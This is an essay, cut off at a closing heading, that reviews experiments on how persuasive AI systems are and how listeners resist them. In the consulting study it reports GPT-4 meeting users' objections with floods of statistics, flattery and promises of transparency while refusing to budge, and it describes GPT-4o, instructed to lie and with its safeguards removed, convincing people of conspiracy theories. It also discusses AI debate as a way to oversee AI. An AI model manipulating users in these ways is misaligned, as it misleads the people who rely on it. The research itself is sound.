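The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else. More people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts. Giving cost listeners very little, so the result may not apply to monthly payments from their own bank accounts.

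It is also unclear whether the number of claims explains this result. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that AI could increase the signing of real petitions by 19.7 points. But its effects on what people believed did not correlate with its effects on what they did, and conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. In the donation study, listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on every persuasive technique the researchers asked about, but this may only mean that people who felt convinced gave high ratings for everything.

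In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three studies who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 points, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation study received a new bonus after about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

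Earlier follow-ups, done after a shorter time, found more of the effect remaining, so opinions apparently keep drifting back toward where they started. In the *Science* study, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and in the *Nature* study, about a third remained after more than a month.

A listener who accepted good evidence and remembered it would have no reason to return to her earlier view unless she later heard something against the evidence. If she did return to it, she may have forgotten the evidence. People who understood the puzzle about Paul and Linda could reconstruct the argument because each step led to the next. A list of figures about housing or immigration is much harder to reconstruct.

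The 1.9 points that remained are hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, since few people would stay polite in this way for months. Politeness could still explain part of the original 12.9. Small lasting effects could matter if people talk to AI systems often, but nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate. Campaigns may also struggle to get voters to complete even one conversation.

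### What the claim counts show

The fully capable AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims with the average effect in 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. In a linear fit, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the effect between groups (R² = 0.89).

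The researchers plotted the number of claims on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling, such as from 10 to 20 or from 20 to 40, goes with the same gain in persuasion. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the full version and made 25 fewer claims, a difference of about 0.17 points per claim. In the *Science* study, where most conversations contained far fewer claims, the figure was 0.30. This difference would be expected if each further claim added less than the one before, although the two studies also differed in other ways.

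Differences between individuals mostly cancel out in group averages, so an R-squared of 0.89 doesn't mean that the number of claims predicts how any one person will respond. There were also only thirteen groups, and they differed in many ways besides the number of claims. For example, champion debaters make more claims than random survey workers, but they probably also choose better ones and explain them more clearly.

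Other evidence also links the AI's persuasiveness to the number of claims it made. After the researchers controlled for the number of claims, AI and human persuaders no longer differed significantly in how persuasive they were. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words. When the AI had to write short, slow messages, listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

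When the *Science* study came out, Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington told Science News that it was an open question why reciting facts makes chatbots more persuasive but not people. The later results suggest that the contrast may be smaller. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, and conversations in which they reported relying mainly on stories, values or questions were no more persuasive than those in which they relied on facts.

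### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues leave open three explanations for why making many factual claims persuades people. Each claim may add some evidence, a longer list may be more likely to include the argument that a given listener cares about, or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. They also raise the possibility that long, rapid messages give listeners less chance to object.

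The idea that each claim adds evidence fits Bayes' rule. Suppose an undecided listener treats every claim as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, which is very weak. Twelve such claims would multiply her odds by 1.1¹², or about 3, and raise her confidence from 50 to 76 percent. Thirty-seven would multiply her odds by about 34 and raise her confidence to 97 percent. Real listeners moved much less, perhaps because many claims overlapped or because the listeners discounted what they heard.

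This explanation also fits the finding that models were less persuasive when they couldn't use facts. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points versus 5.4), as we would expect if they were learning more from it. But it is a mistake to simply add up the claims, even if they are all true. If the AI could have produced 37 equally good claims for the other side, the length of its list is almost no evidence of which side is right.

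A longer list could also persuade more people because only one claim has to change a listener's mind. Suppose each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of doing so. Twelve claims would then persuade 46 percent of listeners (1 − 0.95¹²), and 37 claims would persuade 85 percent. This would explain why extra claims seem to add less and less.

If it were the main explanation, however, personalization should help a lot, because a persuader who knew the listener could start with the right argument. Personalization added less than half a point. That counts against the idea, but not decisively, because a person's age and party may be poor clues to which argument will persuade them. The AI learns more from someone's objection that a policy is too expensive than from their party membership, and every version of the AI could respond to that objection.

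People may instead be impressed by the sheer number of claims, like the uninvolved students in Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment. Many people taking a paid survey about government policy are probably uninvolved too. Treating many claims as a sign of a strong case is a sensible rule of thumb among humans, but Maynard argues that an AI system's fluency doesn't carry the same information.

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (an R-squared of 0.89 against 0.75). This seems to support this explanation, but the same would happen if people weighed every claim carefully and couldn't tell which ones were false. A better test would fill some conversations with true but irrelevant facts, which should persuade nearly as well as relevant ones if people respond to quantity alone.

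Finally, the AI's speed may stop people from thinking of objections. The full version made nearly six claims per reply and the constrained version about two. If a listener thinks for a minute before answering, she has about 10 seconds for each claim from the full version and 30 for each from the constrained one. She also doesn't get the minute and a half she would have spent waiting for a human to type, when she might have noticed a flaw. She could take longer to reply, since the conversation ended only after four minutes of inactivity, but someone doing a survey has little reason to.

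In distraction experiments, interrupting people's objections made only weak messages more persuasive. If the AI benefits from preventing objections, its lead over the slower version should likewise be greatest when its arguments are weakest, which researchers could test. They could also separate the effects of length and speed, which Study 2 changed together, by having an AI send long messages slowly or short ones instantly.

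Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions formed with little thought usually fade faster, but the AI's effect did not fade faster than the human persuaders' effect. About 14 percent of the AI's effect remained, compared with 5 percent of the human persuaders'. This is weak evidence against both the speed explanation and the idea that people merely counted claims, because so little of either effect remained that the two percentages are very uncertain.

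Probably more than one of these explanations is right. There is good evidence that facts contribute to persuasion, because persuasion changed when researchers changed how much the models relied on them. There is much less evidence that people weighed the facts one by one. The explanations differ greatly in what they imply about how well listeners protect themselves.

### Whether listeners notice false premises

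Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up", and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, so differences in accuracy accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in listeners' suspicion. Inaccurate claims were linked as closely as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as closely to persuasion.

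The correlation may understate what people noticed. Someone can think a figure is wrong without accusing anybody of lying. Automated fact-checkers make mistakes, which would weaken any correlation. Some of the inaccurate claims may also have been small slips, such as a date off by a year, that didn't affect the argument. Even so, if people had been good at catching false claims, those who heard the most of them should have been noticeably more suspicious.

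Persuasion with many factual claims is a serious problem for the idea that judging arguments protects people, because a well-reasoned argument can have false premises. The evidence that people judge arguments well comes mostly from cases like the bat and ball puzzle, in which they don't have to check any facts. In a conversation about immigration or housing, the listener may follow every inference correctly and still be misled by a false statistic.

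The usual ways of checking a claim don't help much here. A listener can compare a claim with what she already believes, but a false figure for the number of empty homes will sound as plausible as the true one unless she knows the true one. She can also consider whether the speaker is reliable, but she has only just encountered this one. Andy had to trust Barbara only about Steve's trips to New York, whereas someone who hears 37 claims in fifteen minutes has to take most of them on trust or look them up.

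A check that passes false premises as often as true ones has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't protect the listener or push the speaker to be accurate. Mercier and Sperber expect speakers to improve their arguments because listeners reject bad ones, but a persuader faces no penalty for a false claim that nobody notices. Unnoticed errors also make it harder to rely on Stafford's forecast that people will stop trusting unreliable systems.

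Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of AI persuasion will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on audiences. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but listeners would have had trouble telling which kind they were talking to.

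## Whether true claims keep an advantage over false ones

Listeners who rarely notice a false statistic could still be hard to persuade of a false conclusion, because false conclusions may be harder to argue for. Researchers can test this by having the same persuader argue for a true conclusion with some people and a false one with others, then comparing how much the two groups change their minds.

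Suppose a persuader moves listeners 12 points towards the truth when it argues for a true claim and 2 points away when it argues for a false one. If a coin toss decides its side, listeners end up 5 points closer to the truth on average. If the two movements are equal, listeners gain nothing on average, and whoever chooses the side decides whether they move towards the truth or away from it. A large gap between the two movements would therefore suggest that judging arguments protects people from false claims, while a small gap would suggest that it does little to protect them. But a gap could also appear because the persuader makes less effort when it argues for false claims.

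### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known experiment tested only whether AI could argue people out of conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group talked to it about something else. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 percent of the model's claims as true and none as false.

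The published analysis contained errors, and the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern in June 2026. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the analysis did not screen participants exactly as the article described, and that a code-merging mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the 2,190 first reported. The reduction was still about 20 percent. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, so the main finding looks sound.

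It is less clear why people changed their minds. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tried eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert*, which describes an experiment with 955 people, indicates that the effect doesn't depend on people knowing they are talking to a machine. Both results fit the idea that the facts were the main reason people changed their minds.

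In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) doubt that surveys before and after a conversation can establish this. Someone who imagines that a chatbot draws on all available knowledge may simply defer to it. In the transcripts of the 2024 experiment, they found that some people who resisted were also judging the source. One told the chatbot, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Presenting the AI as a human expert doesn't rule out deference, because people defer to experts too.

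### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, ran three experiments in which 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The analysis included only people who were between 25 and 75 percent confident their theory was true. The researchers randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against the theory in a conversation of up to ten messages from the participant.

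The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed, and the instructions allowed the model to lie and invent evidence. The second gave the same instructions to the standard model. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. A separate AI system, which had web access, scored the accuracy of each factual claim from 0 to 100.

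| Experiment | People | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory (points) | Fall when it argued against (points) | Average accuracy, for / against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| Standard model | 814 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| Standard model told to be truthful | 818 | 4.8 | 11.2 | 90 / 91 |

In the first two experiments, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at debunking them. OpenAI's safeguards made no detectable difference. One participant began 49 percent sure that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and was 99 percent sure after the conversation.

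The false side managed this with less accurate claims, which fits the other evidence that listeners rarely notice inaccuracy. In the first experiment, people rated the false side's arguments as slightly stronger (4.1 against 3.8 out of 5) and thought they had learned more from them. Their trust in AI also rose more, and they didn't see the AI on the false side as any more biased, so nothing in these impressions indicated that it was misleading them. They may have liked it better because it promoted theories they had chosen and already half believed, and so partly agreed with them.

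The averages do not show one difference that favoured true claims. In the first experiment, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 8 percent of those who heard the case for it. Perhaps some people recognised decisive evidence when they heard it. The researchers found this pattern only after looking at the results, so it needs to be replicated.

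The experiments also use conspiracy theories as examples of false claims, but some participants may have named one that is partly true. A theory about where COVID-19 came from is not as clearly false as the theory that the earth is flat. If the AI sometimes argued for a true claim that the researchers counted as false, the experiments understate the advantage of true claims.

Everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy theory then learned that the AI might have misled them. They talked to a second AI, which had read the first conversation and rebutted the first AI's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation. In the second experiment, belief fell by 14.6 points, also to below its original level.

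The new beliefs were therefore easy to reverse, at least under nearly ideal conditions. The correction came immediately, addressed every false claim, and followed an admission by the experimenters. People who hear a misleading argument outside a laboratory seldom get any of this. Because every participant received the correction, the experiments can't show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

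### Requiring the model to be truthful

Instructing the AI to be truthful cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by more than half and barely affected its success at debunking them. The drop occurred partly because the AI failed to promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to. Often it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. The failed conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average.

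The rest of the conversations must have raised belief by about 8 points to produce the overall average of 4.8, since

(0.85 × 8.2) − (0.15 × 14.4) ≈ 4.8.

So roughly half of the drop from 11.9 to 4.8 points came from conversations in which the model didn't follow its instructions, and half came from the model being less persuasive when it did. Costello and colleagues describe the second part as a 67 percent reduction compared with the standard model. But 8 points is about 67 percent *of* 11.9, so the reduction was apparently closer to a third.

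Among theories that the model was willing to argue both for and against, promoting was 3.2 points less effective than debunking, with an interval from 0.2 to 6.1. The claims on each side were almost equally accurate, so the truth seems to have had an advantage here, though probably a small one.

Advocates can mislead people with true statements, which psychologists call paltering. For example, burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel, but steel loses much of its strength well below its melting point. Someone who hears only the first fact may conclude that fire could not have brought down the World Trade Center. Paltering was effective in these three experiments. Belief still rose by 13.4, 9.7 and 8.2 points respectively in the quarter of theory-promoting conversations with the most accurate claims.

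### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Researchers can score quiz answers as right or wrong, which avoids the doubt about whether a conspiracy theory is false. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions and rewarded correct answers. The questions covered trivia, common misconceptions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone. The others chatted with a persuader, which was either Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 people paid for successful persuasion.

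For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful, and the rules banned web searches. A second experiment replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, and used the AI model DeepSeek v3 as the persuader.

| Persuader | Correct answers without a persuader | When it argued for the right answer | When it argued for the wrong answer |
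|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, both when arguing for right answers and when arguing for wrong ones. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers, though this comparison is weaker because the humans came from the first experiment. Averaged over both cases, people paired with a human did exactly as well as those working alone, while people paired with Claude did slightly worse and people paired with DeepSeek did about 5 points worse.

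The raw changes understate people's resistance to wrong answers, because a persuader can mislead them only on questions they would otherwise get right. People working alone got about 30 of every 100 answers wrong and 70 right. Claude corrected 12 of the 30 wrong answers (41 percent) when it told the truth, and turned 15 of the 70 right answers wrong (22 percent) when it didn't. By this measure, its true arguments worked about 1.9 times as often as its false ones. The ratio was 2.4 for the human persuaders and 1.4 for DeepSeek.

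That could reflect what people already knew rather than good judgment of arguments. Suppose that people know the answer to 40 of the 100 questions and guess on the other 60, getting half of those right, which also gives 70 right answers. If nobody can talk them out of an answer they know, all 15 of the answers that Claude spoiled were among the 30 lucky guesses. Claude would then have spoiled half of the lucky guesses and corrected only 41 percent of the wrong ones, so true claims would have had no advantage on questions where people were guessing.

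Knowing some of the answers also helped people judge the persuader. When quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time afterwards, down from 72.6 percent. The drop was similar for DeepSeek, but there was none for human persuaders. As the quiz went on, people became less likely to accept wrong answers from either AI, but their acceptance of right answers did not detectably change.

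This result gives some support to Stafford's prediction that people stop trusting systems that turn out to be unreliable. The result depended on people noticing an error by the AI, which they could do because the quiz mixed questions they knew the answers to with questions they didn't.

Style may have contributed to Claude's lead. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans, and used words like "absolutely" and "completely" more often, which was associated with greater success at persuading. Liu and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory, since other features that accompany such words might explain the effect. If confidence did matter, it would narrow the advantage of true claims, because a model can sound certain whether its answer is true or false.

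### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd ones

Another way to test listeners is to keep the conclusion the same and vary the reasons. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) did this with 663 people in the United Kingdom and two everyday moral dilemmas. In one, somebody has agreed to sell their uncle an old laptop for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online.

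Participants gave their opinion on the dilemma, tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, and then read its advice, which always favoured the selfish option. One group read sensible reasons for the advice, such as what the extra money could pay for. A second group read only the recommendation and a neutral summary of the situation. A third group read that laptops can become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold for $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels foresee fame for anyone who sells for more.

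On a 100-point scale, the recommendation without reasons moved people 6.9 points towards the selfish option, while the absurd reasons moved them 6.9 points away from it. Sensible reasons were not significantly more persuasive than no reasons.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to an AI's advice as long as it seems good enough. The AI's reputation doesn't seem to be why they defer. In an earlier experiment, AdviceAI answered some participants' questions with nonsense, such as recommending interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Those participants rated it much less trustworthy, but its later advice persuaded them about as much as it persuaded everyone else.

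The finding that good reasons added nothing is less certain. The neutral summary mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason to sell online, so people in that group had also read a reason. Judging from the published averages, sensible reasons also moved people by about 10 points, so they may have had a modest benefit that the experiment was too small to detect. A dilemma about a promise to an uncle has no provable answer, so the study shows how people treat poor reasons rather than false conclusions.

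It does show that people reject glaring nonsense, even from a source whose advice they would otherwise follow. But anyone trying to mislead people would leave out an absurd reason like the one about squirrels, and current AI systems can easily produce reasons that sound sensible.

### Where the truth's advantage comes from

True claims did far better in the bat and ball experiment, in which no student gave up a right answer for a wrong one. All the puzzle's premises are in the question, so a persuader can't slip in a false one or hide one that matters, and no valid argument leads from them to the wrong answer, 10 cents. "Truth wins" in such cases because listeners can check the arguments themselves, and only the right answer has one that holds up.

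A trivia question also has a right answer, which anyone could look up later, but people can't demonstrate it within the conversation. Conspiracy theories are even harder to settle, because people disagree about which of many facts are true and which matter.

Part of the truth's advantage must come from the available evidence. David Rand told New Atlas, in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, that there is a lot of debunking information about classic conspiracy theories for a model to collect. He and his colleagues therefore tried a chatbot on people with conspiratorial beliefs about two events that had just happened, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The chatbot, which was instructed to question people's reasoning and to admit when too little was known, was able to counter these theories too.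 Debunking therefore doesn't require a large stock of rebuttals. But the researchers did not have the chatbot argue for the theories, and doing so might be unusually easy while so few facts are known.

Better evidence gives the truth an advantage only if listeners respond to it, and the experiment with a truthful model suggests that they do. When both sides had to use accurate claims, the case against the conspiracy theories was somewhat more persuasive than the case for them, even when the model would argue either side. This advantage disappeared when the model was free to invent evidence. Listeners could apparently tell, to some extent, which evidence made the better case, but not whether it was real. This is roughly what we should expect if, as Mercier and Sperber believe, reasoning deals with how well reasons support a conclusion, because listeners then need some other way to know whether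 the reasons are true.

The largest difference between true and false claims in the conspiracy experiments came from instructions that restricted the model. A company that wants its system to be honest can use such an instruction to give the truth an advantage with all its users, including poor judges of arguments, but someone who wants to deceive people can leave it out. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 are also old models by now, and newer ones may be more reluctant to argue for falsehoods, or better at arguing for them.

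## What listeners can do besides judging the argument

A listener who can't tell real evidence from invented evidence has other ways to protect herself. She can argue back, discount a message because of its source, listen to someone who disagrees with it, or refuse to talk. Each can make her harder to persuade, but it brings her closer to the truth only if it keeps out more false claims than true ones.

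### Arguing back

Objections make a speaker defend the weak points of his case. People seem to raise fewer of them when they think they are talking to a machine. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes studies he ran with S. Jung in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. Some believed their partner was an AI chatbot, and others believed it was another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against the person's initial view. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

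In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many said that AI can't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position is effectively hard-coded. If people argue mainly to convince others, as Mercier and Sperber claim, it makes sense that they lose interest in arguing when the other side can't change its mind. But objections also protect the listener who thinks of them, because they remind her of what the speaker has left out. This is true even if the speaker will never give in, so under the theory she still has a reason to keep objecting, at least silently.

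Causation could also run partly the other way, since people who find a reply convincing have less to object to. And because the best time to exercise is largely a matter of taste, the result doesn't show whether the people who argued more judged any better.

Listeners who argue back can also help a persuader who has good answers. In *Scaling up interactive argumentation by providing counterarguments with a chatbot* (2022), Sacha Altay, Hugo Mercier and colleagues let people pick common objections to genetically modified food and read a prepared reply to each. The replies made people much more favourable to such food, especially those who had most opposed it. But people who read all the replies as a list changed their minds about as much as those who chose among them, which suggests that the answers mattered more than being able to choose them.

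A persuader with a wrong conclusion can answer objections too. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports on a study of 72 employees of the Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the model's replies. (Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps because he counts everyone in a larger experiment.)

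When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to respond with more statistics to support it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes this as a flood of unrequested data and analyses. If the consultant persisted, GPT-4's replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of appeals to logic, the model's credibility and its rapport with the user.

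How much a listener learns from challenging a speaker depends on how much more often the speaker backs down when wrong than when right. Suppose a colleague defends 90 percent of her right answers when questioned, but only 50 percent of her wrong ones. Her refusal to give in has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so it is modest evidence that she is right. Suppose an AI system instead defends 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. The ratio is then only about 1.06, so its refusal to give in is almost no evidence that it is right, although any statistics it adds in its defense may make its case look stronger.

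The study is better evidence of how GPT-4 behaved than of how that behavior affected the consultants. It did not randomly assign some of them to accept the first answer, so it can't show that questioning the model led to worse decisions. GPT-4 is also several years old, and newer models may concede more readily. Still, the researchers sensibly suggest that employees check facts outside the chat, where the system that made the claim doesn't also choose the evidence for it.

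### Discounting the source

Listeners could also trust a message less because an AI wrote it. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content, and lawmakers in the United States have proposed similar rules. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such labels change how much an argument persuades people.

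In one experiment, 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. Some participants were told that the author was an expert AI model, others that it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written were about 1 point less persuasive than those labelled as human-written, though the interval for this difference ran from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more. The AI label made practically no difference compared with no label.

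Most participants believed what they read about the author, including about 95 percent of those who saw the AI label. But they didn't treat it as a reason to change their response. For older people, however, the AI label made a message about 3 points less persuasive than the human label did.

Participants may have been right to ignore the label. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected the factual errors in the messages, so participants who discounted the messages would have rejected mostly sound information. The label also described the AI as an expert and didn't mention that it had been instructed to persuade.

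Tomaino's participants reacted differently to the same kind of replies when they thought an AI had written them. Gallegos's participants read a single message and had nobody to argue with, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Perhaps believing that an AI is speaking matters mainly when it discourages people from answering back. If so, telling people that they are chatting with an AI could make them easier to persuade, which is the opposite of what a warning should do. The evidence for this is mixed, because AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories whether or not the researchers presented it as a human expert.

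Listeners might still be cautious when an AI contradicts experts. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom to imagine a city that planned to build automatic flood barriers. Experts had assessed the project and recommended a budget that set money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget, then questioned an assistant built on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

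Between 54 and 60 percent of the people who had approved the budget now rejected it, depending on which version of the assistant they had used. Only 9.5 percent of those who had rejected it switched to approving it. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert.

That conclusion is too strong. The experts couldn't reply to the assistant, which ended its answers by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. A human critic with the same arguments might have been just as persuasive, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison. The scenario also had no right answer, so changing one's mind wasn't an error. The experiment does show that an expert recommendation gives little protection when the listener hears an assistant argue against it and the experts don't reply.

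One result counts against Maynard's suggestion that an AI system's warmth helps it get past people's vigilance. A friendly tone, with praise and emojis, did not make people trust the assistant more. Used alone, this tone reduced the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points, as did references to the person's job or hobbies. The plain assistant was the most persuasive, though one with both features did about as well.

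Distrust didn't reliably make people more cautious either. Participants who said they knew more about AI trusted the assistant's competence less but were more likely to follow its advice. Yazan and colleagues suggest that such people may overrate their ability to judge that advice. Since participants rated their own knowledge, some may have been more confident in general.

### Hearing an opponent

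An opponent can supply what a persuader leaves out, as long as both search about as hard for arguments. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using debate to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. The proposal rests on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than maintaining one.

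Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, and the judge can ask questions. An early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), found that judges were right 84 percent of the time with human debaters and 74 percent with a single human adviser. AI debaters had no such advantage over a single AI adviser (78 against 80 percent). The AI systems of the time were poor liars, and judges did better with a dishonest AI adviser than with an honest one.

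Debate did have an advantage when the persuaders were better. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read. A tool marked which quotations came from the story, so people could recognise some false premises without reading the story. They were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after hearing one adviser, and 60 percent with no help.

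Khan and colleagues also made the systems more persuasive, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. This made the judge more accurate when the systems debated each other, but less accurate when a single system advised it. Persuasiveness can therefore help or harm a listener, depending on whether she hears a reply.

People seldom learn what a story says from two rival debaters, however, and most disputed questions have no text that settles them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the disease and half sceptical of them. Over three rounds, they questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, which could cite reference sources in both cases.

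Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The debates were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and each participant judged only one. Across all versions of the experiment, 507 people took part.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after an AI debate | Accuracy before and after one AI adviser |
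|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

The first row compares people who had help with people who had none, while the other rows compare the same people before and after.

In Rahman's experiment, judges' accuracy rose from 62 to 84 percent when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from 61 to 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. These effects were about the same size, so the adviser's average effect was tiny. Accuracy depended much more on who chose which side the adviser argued than on how well the judges evaluated its arguments.

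Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23 percent of sessions with one adviser, compared with 9 percent of debates. Sceptical judges improved after both, and the difference between the two formats could easily have been due to chance.

Debate also made people's confidence more realistic. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says "50 percent" gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, which is worse than always saying "50 percent."

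The advantage of debate in Carro's experiment is less certain. The judges who heard a debate started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so they would have improved by about 9 points if they had guessed again at random. There were only about 90 of them, so their final accuracy of 58 percent could also have been luck. On its own, the experiment is modest evidence for debate, though its result is in the same direction as Rahman's.

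A single adviser also does badly in these experiments partly because the researchers make it wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) makes this objection, pointing out that an adviser may have to defend an answer that it would not endorse. Rahman's figures show how much this matters. If an adviser is right a share *q* of the time, and judges respond to it as they did in the experiment, their accuracy will be

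0.84 × *q* + 0.37 × (1 − *q*).

This reaches the 70 percent that judges achieved after a debate when *q* is about 0.7. A listener does better consulting one adviser that is usually right than holding a debate, but a debate is better if the side the adviser takes depends on somebody else's interests. The listener may find it hard to tell which situation she is in.

She could ask another AI to judge the argument. The researchers who studied the Boston consultants recommend that companies use separate AI "judge agents" to criticise other AIs' output. The evidence on AI judges is mixed. GPT-4o judges that imitated Rahman's participants were right 78.5 percent of the time after a debate, more often than the participants themselves. In Carro's experiments, debate helped some models and misled others. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy, for example, fell from 85 to 79 percent, although that drop could have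 been due to chance.

The debaters in these experiments were copies of one model, so they were equally able. But someone who controls both speakers can arrange for one to lose. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes an experiment with 480 people in Japan in which a second AI raised objections to the persuader's case. As the title indicates, people tended to be persuaded when the second AI gave in. Listeners are therefore better protected when they choose the opponent themselves, for instance by asking a rival company's system for the strongest case against what they have just heard.

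### Talking it over with other people

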